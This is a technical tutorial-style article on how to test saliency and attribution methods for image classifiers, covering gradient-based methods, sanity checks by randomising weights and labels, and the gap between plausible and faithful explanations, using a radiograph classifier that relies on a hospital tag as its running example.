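# How to test what an explanation method can and cannot tell you about a model

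## Explanation methods, and why a convincing picture is not evidence

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of what the model's output depends on. These methods are mainly used on neural networks, which compute their output from very many numerical weights. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why the network labeled one photograph "gazelle" and another "goat". For image classifiers, the account is usually a saliency map, or attribution, which is an image the size of the input in which each pixel has a score for its relevance to one output. Engineers use these maps to debug models and look for bias, and some hope the maps will help satisfy regulators who ask for reasons.

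People have often judged saliency maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter approach, in which researchers name the task the explanation should support, work out what the explanation must depend on to support it, and run tests that can rule the method out.

Suppose an engineer receives a classifier that scores chest radiographs for pneumonia. The training images came from several hospitals, each of which prints its own tag in the corner of the film, and one hospital treats far sicker patients than the rest. The tag therefore predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease, which makes it a spurious signal. The engineer wants to know whether the classifier relies on the tag. She has a saliency map that looks convincing, and she has to decide how much it should count as evidence.

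### The methods and their formulas

A classifier is a function $S:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$. It takes a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values, computes a score $S_c$ for each of $C$ classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency method is a function $E$ that returns one number for each pixel.

The simplest choice is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

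which gives the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew maps of this kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For a linear model, $S(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is simply the list of weights $w$. For a deep network it tends to look like static.

Gradient times input multiplies the two pixel by pixel (the symbol $\odot$ stands for that operation):

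$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from the linear case, where $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. This makes the maps sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-white edge in the input can appear in the product even when the gradient has no edge there. A pixel with value zero also always scores zero. If black is zero and the hospital prints its tag in black, the map cannot highlight the tag, however the classifier uses it.

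Both of these maps fail when the score saturates. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example built from a ReLU, the standard network unit that outputs $\max(z,0)$. Let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and move $x$ from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but it went flat at $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only variable in the problem gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often all zeros, that stands for the absence of features:

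$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 \nabla S_c\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $S_c(x)-S_c(\bar{x})$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Checking this sum can catch mistakes. For example, Adebayo and colleagues give integrated gradients for a linear model as $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$, which would account for only half of the change; the correct answer is $(x-\bar{x})\odot w$. The extra factor of one half doesn't change the picture or the ranking of pixels, so their argument still holds. The black tag still gets no attribution if the baseline is a black image, because $x-\bar{x}$ is zero wherever the film is black.

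SmoothGrad goes after the static. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the partial derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply. So they average the maps of many noisy copies:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond about 50 copies.

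Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Let $f^l$ be the activation at layer $l$ on the forward pass and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from the layer above on the way back. At each ReLU the rule is

$$R^l=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^l>0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

The ordinary gradient imposes only the condition on $f^l$. Guided Backpropagation's extra condition discards every negative signal, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes as masking out any unit whose contribution on the backward pass was negative. The resulting maps are crisp, but they are no longer derivatives of the class score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues show the effect of this in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They computed Guided Backpropagation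 maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph containing both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical.

Their own method, GradCAM, works at the last convolutional layer, where a network holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$ that still keep track of position. It weights each feature map by its average gradient over the $Z$ positions and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

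GradCAM does separate the cat from the dog, but its map is coarse. On the networks VGG and AlexNet, the map is 14 by 14 cells, so a small hospital tag might fill one cell. Guided GradCAM enlarges this map and multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to get the detail back.

Other methods need no gradient with respect to pixels. LIME hides random sets of image regions, records the class score each time, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the regions' scores. SHAP estimates how much each region adds to the score, averaged over many combinations of the other regions being present or absent. Concept activation testing, or TCAV, tests the effect of concepts instead of pixels. The user collects examples of a concept, such as films with a given tag, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from random images, and checks how often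 a step in that direction raises the class score. Training-point ranking orders training examples by how much each one influenced the output under study.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Smilkov and colleagues report that they had no ground truth for judging their maps, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images for visual coherence, meaning highlights on the object and none on the background. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise credits SmoothGrad with maps that are closer to human expectations. But if the radiograph classifier does rely on the tag, a correct map highlights the corner of the film and therefore scores worse on visual coherence. Smilkov and colleagues recognize this difficulty and allow that even the static might be a true description of what the network does.

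*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach a concrete goal. In practice, measuring utility means comparing task performance with and without the explanation.

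An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Say the pneumonia classifier does rely on the tag.

- A map that neatly shades a cloudy patch in the left lung is plausible. It is also false, and the engineer who believes it ships a broken model.
- A map might score every pixel correctly but spread the tag's share over thousands of faint specks among thousands of others. It is faithful. No radiologist finds it convincing, and the engineer, who cannot pick the tag out of the speckle, decides no better than she would have without it.
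- Now take a procedure that lights up the left margin of the film whenever the classifier is right and the right margin whenever it is wrong. As an account of the diagnosis it is absurd, and it reflects nothing about how the score came about. But a radiologist who works out the code will overrule the classifier at the right moments, so it is useful.

The margin procedure is a variant of a fictional case from Jacovi and Goldberg. In their case, a text classifier's heat-map marks random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better with this heat-map even though its scores are meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

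They also want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, since people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Radiologists know which evidence in a film a doctor should use, but the engineer is asking which evidence the classifier does use. The two coincide when the classifier is sound, which is what she is trying to find out.

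The gap between faithful and useful explanations also appears in practice. Sun reports that highlighted words that scored well on faithfulness measures were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the context it was given.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a classifier, training data or a label. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs, computed on Inception v3, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Several of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. Guided Backpropagation and its variants came closest, and these methods also barely responded when the researchers randomised the network's weights. When the researchers blanked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again, the new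 Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps looked much like the old ones.

Why would a procedure that runs through a neural network end up drawing edges? Adebayo and colleagues answer for a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds everything up (sum-pooling):

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big).$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

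$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The gradient at a pixel depends on the pixel values only through the on-off pattern of the nine units around that pixel. In a uniform stretch of the image, the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

For example, suppose a filter subtracts the pixel on the right from the pixel on the left in each of three rows, then adds the three differences. The image is dark (0) on its left half and bright (1) on its right half. The filter outputs 0 in the flat parts and −3 in the two columns that touch the step. Adebayo and colleagues count a unit at exactly 0 as on, so only those two columns are off. The formula then gives a gradient of 0 everywhere except in the four columns around the step, where it is −3, −3, 3 and 3. The map is a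 clean vertical line, even though nobody trained the filter or used any labels.

Adebayo and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens in a deep stack of such layers. The resemblance is also limited evidence against a method, because much of the information in an image lies in its edges. A good classifier probably responds to them, and a faithful map of it would then look edge-like too. You therefore cannot tell from an edge-like map alone whether the method ignores the model or describes it well. The plain gradient, for example, draws edges in the tiny network and still passes the randomisation tests on large ones.

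People come to the picture already holding a theory, which creates a risk that Adebayo and colleagues identify as confirmation bias, the habit of reading what one sees as support for what one already believes. Someone who knows the photograph shows a bird sees the bird's outline in the map and concludes that the classifier found the bird. The risk is greater with the radiograph because it has edges everywhere. An edge-like map traces both the ribs and border of the heart, which reassures an engineer who trusts the classifier, and the printed letters of the hospital tag, which alarms one who suspects it. If the method would have drawn the same picture whether or not the classifier relied on the tag, the picture should not change either engineer's estimate of whether it did.

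### Putting a number on "looks alike"

Claiming that two maps are similar requires a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues use several, of which the structural similarity index and rank correlation matter most here.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. For one window of each image, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ and two small constants $k_1,k_2$ that prevent division by zero,

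$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+k_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+k_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+k_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2)}.$$

It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Spearman rank correlation ignores the values and compares only the order in which the two maps place the pixels. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

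which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

Here are two maps of six pixels each.

| Pixel | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6 | 2 |

On a screen, both maps look like one bright dot on a nearly black background. Their SSIM, computed over a single window, is about 0.997. But apart from the bright dot, they rank the pixels in exactly opposite order, so the squared rank differences sum to 40 and $\rho=1-240/210\approx-0.14$. Both numbers are correct. An engineer who needs only the most important pixel can use either map, but the maps disagree about which pixel comes second.

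A second trap is that many displays show only the size of an attribution, not whether the pixel counted for or against the class. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) look identical in such a display. Their rank correlation is 1 if the signs are dropped and −1 if they are kept, so Adebayo and colleagues report it both ways.

To check what a score of zero looks like, they also compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average scores were within 0.001 of zero on SSIM and on both versions of rank correlation. This is somewhat reassuring, but noise is an easy comparison because it shares nothing with the maps, whereas two maps of the same photograph have the photograph in common. SSIM also has weaknesses as a test score.

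### When the picture improves and the model does not

The edge detector casts doubt on methods that may be ignoring the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) presents evidence that even when a method does respond to the model, a sensible-looking map doesn't necessarily mean a sensible model. The paper studies explanation-guided learning, in which developers show the model during training which part of each image should matter, hoping that it will come to rely on that part.

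Their images show clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, and the task is to name the garment. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training data: a coloured square in the corner, a background that goes with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. The coloured square is the same kind of shortcut as the hospital tag. Because the researchers pasted in the garments, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to them.

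They then trained two kinds of network with several objectives. Two of these change the input images. Sufficiency adds training on images with everything but the garment blanked out, and Uncertainty trains the network to avoid confident predictions when the garment is removed. The other two act on the explanation. Invariance penalises gradient attribution that falls outside the garment, and Alignment trains the network so that its gradient map matches the garment's outline. A combined objective used all four.

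Dembinsky and colleagues measured behaviour by testing accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted anything, and on images containing only the garment or only the shortcut. They measured plausibility as the share of attribution that fell on the garment, for six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records the change in score).

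Sufficiency improved behaviour most, raising accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and shifting the network's reliance towards the garment, but it had only a modest effect on plausibility. Invariance and Alignment improved plausibility most, placing up to 14 points more attribution on the garment on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. The objectives that produced the most plausible pictures therefore improved the model's behaviour less than Sufficiency did.

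The gains in plausibility were also clearest for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are closely related to the signal used in training, and weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Agreement among three gradient-based maps is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods.

I would treat these numbers with some caution. The images are synthetic, and Sufficiency helped much less with the colour cast, which blanking out the background does not remove. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the same test images they used to report the improvement, which somewhat inflates all the accuracy gains. I don't expect these limitations to make plausibility a reliable stand-in for behaviour, because the mismatch also occurs in reverse. For networks trained without guidance, maps that pointed at the coloured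 square could score very well on a test of faithfulness. Those maps looked wrong because the network was relying on the square. And a supplier who had trained the pneumonia classifier with Alignment could give the engineer maps that highlight the lungs while the tag still affected the score.

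## Stating the task and what the explanation must depend on

People who use explanation methods often have only a vague idea of what the explanation is for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. More than half named increasing trust as a goal, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. These answers are probably related, because nobody can check whether a saliency map improves trust in the radiograph classifier without first saying whose trust they mean and whether the classifier deserves it.

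Published research has the same gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. These shares are approximate, since the researchers agreed with the model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

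### Five things to write down

An aim like "understand the model" becomes testable once we specify five things: the user, the question, the possible answers, what the right answer depends on, and a control condition in which the user does the task without the explanation.

The task statement names the user first because different users usually have different questions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users and auditors, and matches each group with its decisions. With the radiograph classifier, a radiologist decides whether to overrule the score on one film, while the engineer decides whether to release the classifier, so a map could help the radiologist but be useless to the engineer.

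Listing the possible answers ensures that some of them can be wrong. The question "Where is the classifier looking?" can't be answered wrongly, because any map would count as an answer.

The right answer may depend on the model's weights, the labels in its training data, the input, or some combination of these. Identifying these dependencies matters most for testing, because an explanation that ignores a dependency will sometimes mislead.

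It is easy to choose the wrong control condition. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a highly cited study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's prediction together with an explanation. The study had no condition with the prediction alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, believe that any explanation will beat none on most measures, so comparing an explanation with no explanation may also be too easy a test. An engineer who wants to know whether her saliency maps help should therefore also try working with the output of an edge detector.

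For the engineer, the specification might look like this:

- User: an engineer who can run the classifier on any film and must decide whether to release it.
- Question: if another hospital's tag replaced the one on the film and nothing else changed, would the classifier's decision change on more than one film in a hundred?
- Possible answers: yes or no.
- What the answer depends on: the weights and the films. The training labels matter only through the weights they produced.
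- Control condition: the same engineer with the same films and scores, but no map.

The threshold of one in a hundred is arbitrary, and she should set it according to how much harm a wrong decision would do. She needs some threshold because almost any change to the pixels will move a network's score slightly. The specification doesn't mention the true diagnoses, because a classifier could be right about every film she has and still rely on the tag. She could also answer this question by editing the tags and running the classifier again, so any map should be compared with that baseline.

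Adebayo and colleagues name three tasks an explanation might support: finding outliers, explaining the input-output relationship a model has learned, and debugging. They don't describe the tasks in detail, so the details below are one reasonable way to specify them for the radiographs.

| | Finding outliers | Explaining the learned relationship | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Person cleaning the training set | Clinical researcher | Engineer maintaining the classifier |
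| Question | Does this film have the wrong diagnosis attached? | Which signs in a film raise the pneumonia score? | Why did the classifier get this film wrong? |
| Possible answers | Yes or no, for each film | Raises, lowers or no effect, for each sign on a list | Bad labels, damaged weights, wrongly scaled input, or none of these |
| Answer depends on | Film and labels | Weights, and labels through them | Any of the three |
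| Control condition | Checking films in random order | Guessing from a medical textbook | Accuracy figures and training logs |

Small changes to the question can change what the answer depends on. Someone looking for films scanned upside down is also looking for outliers, but an edge detector might find those well from the pixels alone, and rejecting it for ignoring the model would be a mistake. Finding wrong diagnoses requires the labels. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about the learned relationship with an example from CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to the scans at random, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

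### The invariance argument

Let $s$ be the weights, the training data and the input together. Let $A(s)$ be the right answer to the task given $s$, and let $E(s)$ be the explanation that the method returns. The user has some rule $g$ for turning an explanation into an answer. The argument has four steps.

1. Find a transformation $T$ that changes the right answer, so that $A(T(s))\neq A(s)$.
2. Run the method in both situations, and suppose the explanation comes out the same, so that $E(T(s))=E(s)$.
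3. Any rule that reads only the explanation then gives the same answer both times: $g(E(T(s)))=g(E(s))$.
4. The two right answers differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one of the situations.

Adebayo and colleagues use the term "invariance" for a transformation that leaves a method's explanation unchanged. They conclude that when an invariance is incompatible with what the task requires, "we can safely reject the method."

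To apply this, the engineer could train two classifiers of the same design, one on the films as they arrived and the other on films whose tags she has shuffled among the hospitals, so that a tag no longer predicts anything. By editing tags, she confirms that the first classifier relies on them and the second doesn't. Then she computes a map of the same film for each classifier. If the two maps are identical, nobody can tell from the map which classifier produced it. If she guesses "relies on the tag" with probability $p$ whenever she sees that map, she is right with probability $p$ for the first classifier and $1-p$ for the second, which averages to one half.

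The argument covers every possible reader, so it needs no experiment with people. It assumes that the reader has only the explanation. The engineer also sees the pneumonia scores, and if the two classifiers score the film differently, she might be able to tell them apart. But she had those scores without the map, so the map added nothing to this comparison.

One pair of situations proves only that the method sometimes fails. Rejecting the method for the task requires a pair that resembles what the user could meet, so two trained classifiers make a better test here than, say, two single-neuron networks. The rejection also applies only to the setting tested, because, as Chaszczewicz points out, a method that fails with one combination of network and task may still respond to the weights in another.

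If the maps differ, the engineer has lost one reason to reject the method but hasn't gained much reason to trust it. Suppose a procedure computes a checksum of the weights and displays it as a pattern of grey squares. Changing almost any weight changes the pattern, so the procedure passes practically any test of whether it depends on the weights, yet it is useless for finding hospital tags. To certify a method, a tester would have to show that some rule the user can follow gets the right answer in every situation she might face, and a finite set of comparisons can't show that. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly describe their tests as sanity checks to perform before deploying a method.

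### Nearly unchanged is weaker than unchanged

Step 2 requires the two explanations to be identical. In experiments they are usually only similar, and the difference between them may contain the information the user needs.

Suppose each map measures 224 by 224 pixels and the hospital tag covers 200 of those pixels. The tag's pixels take the top 200 ranks in one classifier's map and the bottom 200 in the other's, while the remaining pixels keep the same order. The two maps are almost as different as they could be on the engineer's question, yet their rank correlation is about 0.98 because the tag makes up only 0.4% of the pixels.

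Maps can also differ in their signs. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, maps from integrated gradients and from gradient times input still looked like the originals. Their rank correlation with the originals stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Anyone who claims that two maps are "nearly the same" should therefore specify who or what will read them. An engineer looking at a screen will miss a faint difference that a script comparing pixel values can detect. If people sort the two sets of maps no better than chance, that is good evidence against using the method by eye, though a better display might make the difference visible. It also helps to measure similarity in the part of the map that contains the answer, which for the engineer is inside the tag.

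### The opposite error

An explanation can also change when the right answer does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a clean example. They start with a network that takes an image $x$, and build a second network that takes the same image with a constant $m$ added, $x+m$. The second network has the same weights, but its first-layer biases absorb the shift. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the new bias is

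$$b_2=b_1-w^\top m,$$

so that

$$w^\top(x+m)+b_2=w^\top x+b_1.$$

Every unit in the first layer and in the layers above it therefore computes the same value as before. The two networks give the same output for corresponding images and have the same gradients.

Some attributions still differ. For example, a unit with one input, a weight of 4 and a bias of 0 outputs 1 for a pixel value of 0.25. If we shift the pixel by −1, to −0.75, and raise the bias to 4 to compensate, the output is still 1. Gradient times input gives $4\times 0.25=1$ in the first case and $4\times(-0.75)=-3$ in the second. The pixel now appears to count against the output, although only the way the image file represents brightness has changed.

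Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. When the baseline was set to the darkest pixel value in the data, integrated gradients gave identical maps, because the baseline shifted with the images. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

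They then used the weakness to plant a picture of their choosing. To make gradient times input return some attribution $\hat{s}$ for an image $x$, choose

$$m=\frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1/\partial x}-x,$$

where $f_1$ is the first network's output and the division is pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then $\hat{s}$ divided by the gradient, and multiplying by the gradient gives back $\hat{s}$. Kindermans and colleagues chose a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both displayed a cat as the explanation for a digit. This time the darkest-pixel baseline didn't help, since a uniform baseline can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

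A reasonable defence of integrated gradients is that its answers ought to differ, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The method compares the image with a black one in the first case and with a white one in the second. But an engineer who leaves the baseline at zero may not know which comparison she is making. The black hospital tag gets no attribution when her software stores black as 0 but can get a great deal when it stores black as −1, even though the tag's effect on the decision is the same in both cases. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data first would undo this shift but would not undo other transformations.

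This kind of error justifies rejecting a method less directly than an invariance does. When the explanation changes and the right answer doesn't, a careful reader might still get the right answer both times, for instance by first converting both images to the same encoding. The tester therefore has to specify how the user reads the map and show that the reading changes. Stability alone is also weak evidence in a method's favour. Guided Backpropagation was perfectly stable here even though it barely responds to randomised weights, and a method that always returned the same picture would be perfectly stable too.

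A tester who wants to check for stability also needs to know that the correct explanation is the same for both models, and matching predictions are not enough to show this. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, question the assumption that models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, and cite evidence that models with comparable performance can produce quite different explanations. The engineer might have two classifiers that agree on every film in her test set, though only one uses the tag. A method that returned different maps for them would be working properly. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this problem because their two networks are identical inside as well as in their outputs.

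### Six requirements for an evaluation

Together with other work on evaluation, these arguments support a short list of requirements.

1. It is specific to a task. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for a stated task, stakeholders and success criteria, and do not want a single universal benchmark.
2. It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against the method. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals have to meet this standard before anyone can use them to fix the model.
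3. It tests whether the explanation changes when the right answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues do.
4. It tests whether the explanation stays put when the right answer does, as Kindermans and colleagues do. Orgad and colleagues add that people can't safely act on explanations that vary with the random seed.
5. It includes cases with a known answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tests nine widely used methods in this way on images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations.
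6. It compares the method with a simple baseline. Orgad and colleagues want baselines from outside interpretability, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

Whether a claim can be falsified depends on the test cases as well as its wording. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron becomes active for the male doctors and leads the model to choose a masculine word. It could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and testing it on sentences like those in the training text can't show which. The engineer has the same problem if every film from one hospital shows pneumonia and no other film does. She needs films that have the tag or the disease but not both.

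Tests with known answers can also mislead, because the tester knows what they put into the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. Chaszczewicz reports a case from research on networks that classify graphs. The testers plant one pattern for each of two classes, but the network learns to detect only one of the patterns and assigns graphs without it to the other class. An explanation method that doesn't highlight the unused pattern is then correct, but the test marks it wrong. This is why the engineer in the test above edits the tags to confirm what each classifier does before she looks at any maps.

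### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how much they involve people and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. Here, engineers would audit real radiograph classifiers with and without maps, and the tester would count how many bad classifiers they released. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by another person.

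Human-grounded evaluations use a simpler task, often with members of the public. Participants might predict a model's output from the input and the explanation, say what would have to change for the output to be different, or choose the better of two explanations. The last task is almost useless to the engineer because it measures how plausible the explanations seem.

Functionally grounded evaluations use a formal measure, such as how few pixels a map highlights, as a proxy for explanation quality, and involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure, though it may also suit immature methods and cases where human experiments would be unethical. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes functionally grounded evaluation as the dominant approach in the literature.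 Of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule for choosing among the levels is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim that their maps are sparser can count pixels, but if they claim that the maps help engineers catch hospital tags, they have to test engineers. The invariance argument is an exception. It involves no people, so it belongs to the functionally grounded level, and a favourable result still needs validation from a user study. But when researchers use the argument to reject a method, they don't need a user study, because the argument already applies to every user.

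### Can an explanation method be good in general?

The main case for evaluating explanation methods without reference to a task is practical. The methods contradict one another, so users need some way to choose between them, but studies with experts are slow and expensive, and nobody can run one for every combination of method and task. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes AXE, a general framework that needs no ground truth and favours explanations that correctly identify the features most predictive of the model's outputs.

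General results would be more useful if tasks had a lot in common, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a way to find out whether they do. Their proposal uses a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. If a few factors, such as how much time the user has or whether the question concerns one decision or the whole model, explain most of the table, results from some tasks would predict results for others. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, since each cell requires a real application. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) takes up the idea and makes identifying those factors a separate step that guides the design of the method.

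Chaszczewicz argues the other side from the history of three families of methods: saliency maps, explanations based on language models' attention weights, and explanations for graph networks. In each family, researchers introduced methods with simple demonstrations, then found serious failures, and then produced conflicting evaluations. One team tested methods for graph networks on ten real datasets and made a decision tree for choosing among them, but the best method on a new dataset wasn't in the tree. Chaszczewicz also cites a theorem that a broad class of attribution methods can't generally beat random guessing at identifying spurious features, even when the methods have attractive mathematical properties.

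Even studies of the same task can conflict. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit-card fraud detection that used the same problem and the same group of experts, with slightly different experimental setups. One found that explanations helped, and the other found no significant difference. The control condition and the exact question can matter as much as the task.

The disagreement matters less for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a method returns the same map whatever the weights are, it fails for every task whose answer depends on the weights, so there is no need to repeat the test for each one. A good general score doesn't show that a method will work for a particular task, because an explanation could correctly identify most of the features that predict the classifier's output and still miss the tag.

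Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating general measures as hypotheses. A measure such as stability can stand in for testing people on a task once a study has shown that it predicts how well they do that task. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording how researchers measured an explanation's quality and under what conditions the measurement is valid. Before picking a method from a published ranking of faithfulness scores, the engineer would want that form to include evidence that the higher-ranked methods are better at exposing spurious signals like her tag.

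## Randomising the model and the labels

The invariance argument needs a change that alters the right answer, and the most drastic is to destroy what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this by overwriting a trained network's weights with random numbers and, separately, by training networks on shuffled labels. Either procedure leaves a network that can only guess on new images, so a map that describes how the original network recognises a bird should change.

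### Overwriting the weights

For the engineer with the radiograph classifier, the test of the weights would go like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of films and compute a map for each one with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random draws, leave the other layers alone, and compute the maps again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
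4. After each step, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals, and plot the average similarity against the number of layers randomised.

The maps should always explain the same output. A randomised network will often rank a different class first, and a map for a different class could look different for that reason alone.

Adebayo and colleagues call this procedure cascading randomisation. It shows how much of a map survives as more layers are randomised, but it can't show which layer the map depends on, because by the fifth step four other layers are already random. To test each layer separately, they also ran an independent version, in which the tester restores each layer before randomising the next.

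The test matters for any task whose answer depends on the weights. Debugging is the clearest case, since a map that looks the same for a sound network and a damaged one can't help find the damaged weights. The engineer's question about the hospital tag also depends on the weights. Someone looking for films scanned upside down can ignore the test, because the answer depends on the films. The engineer can run the test with only the classifier and some films, without training data or retraining.

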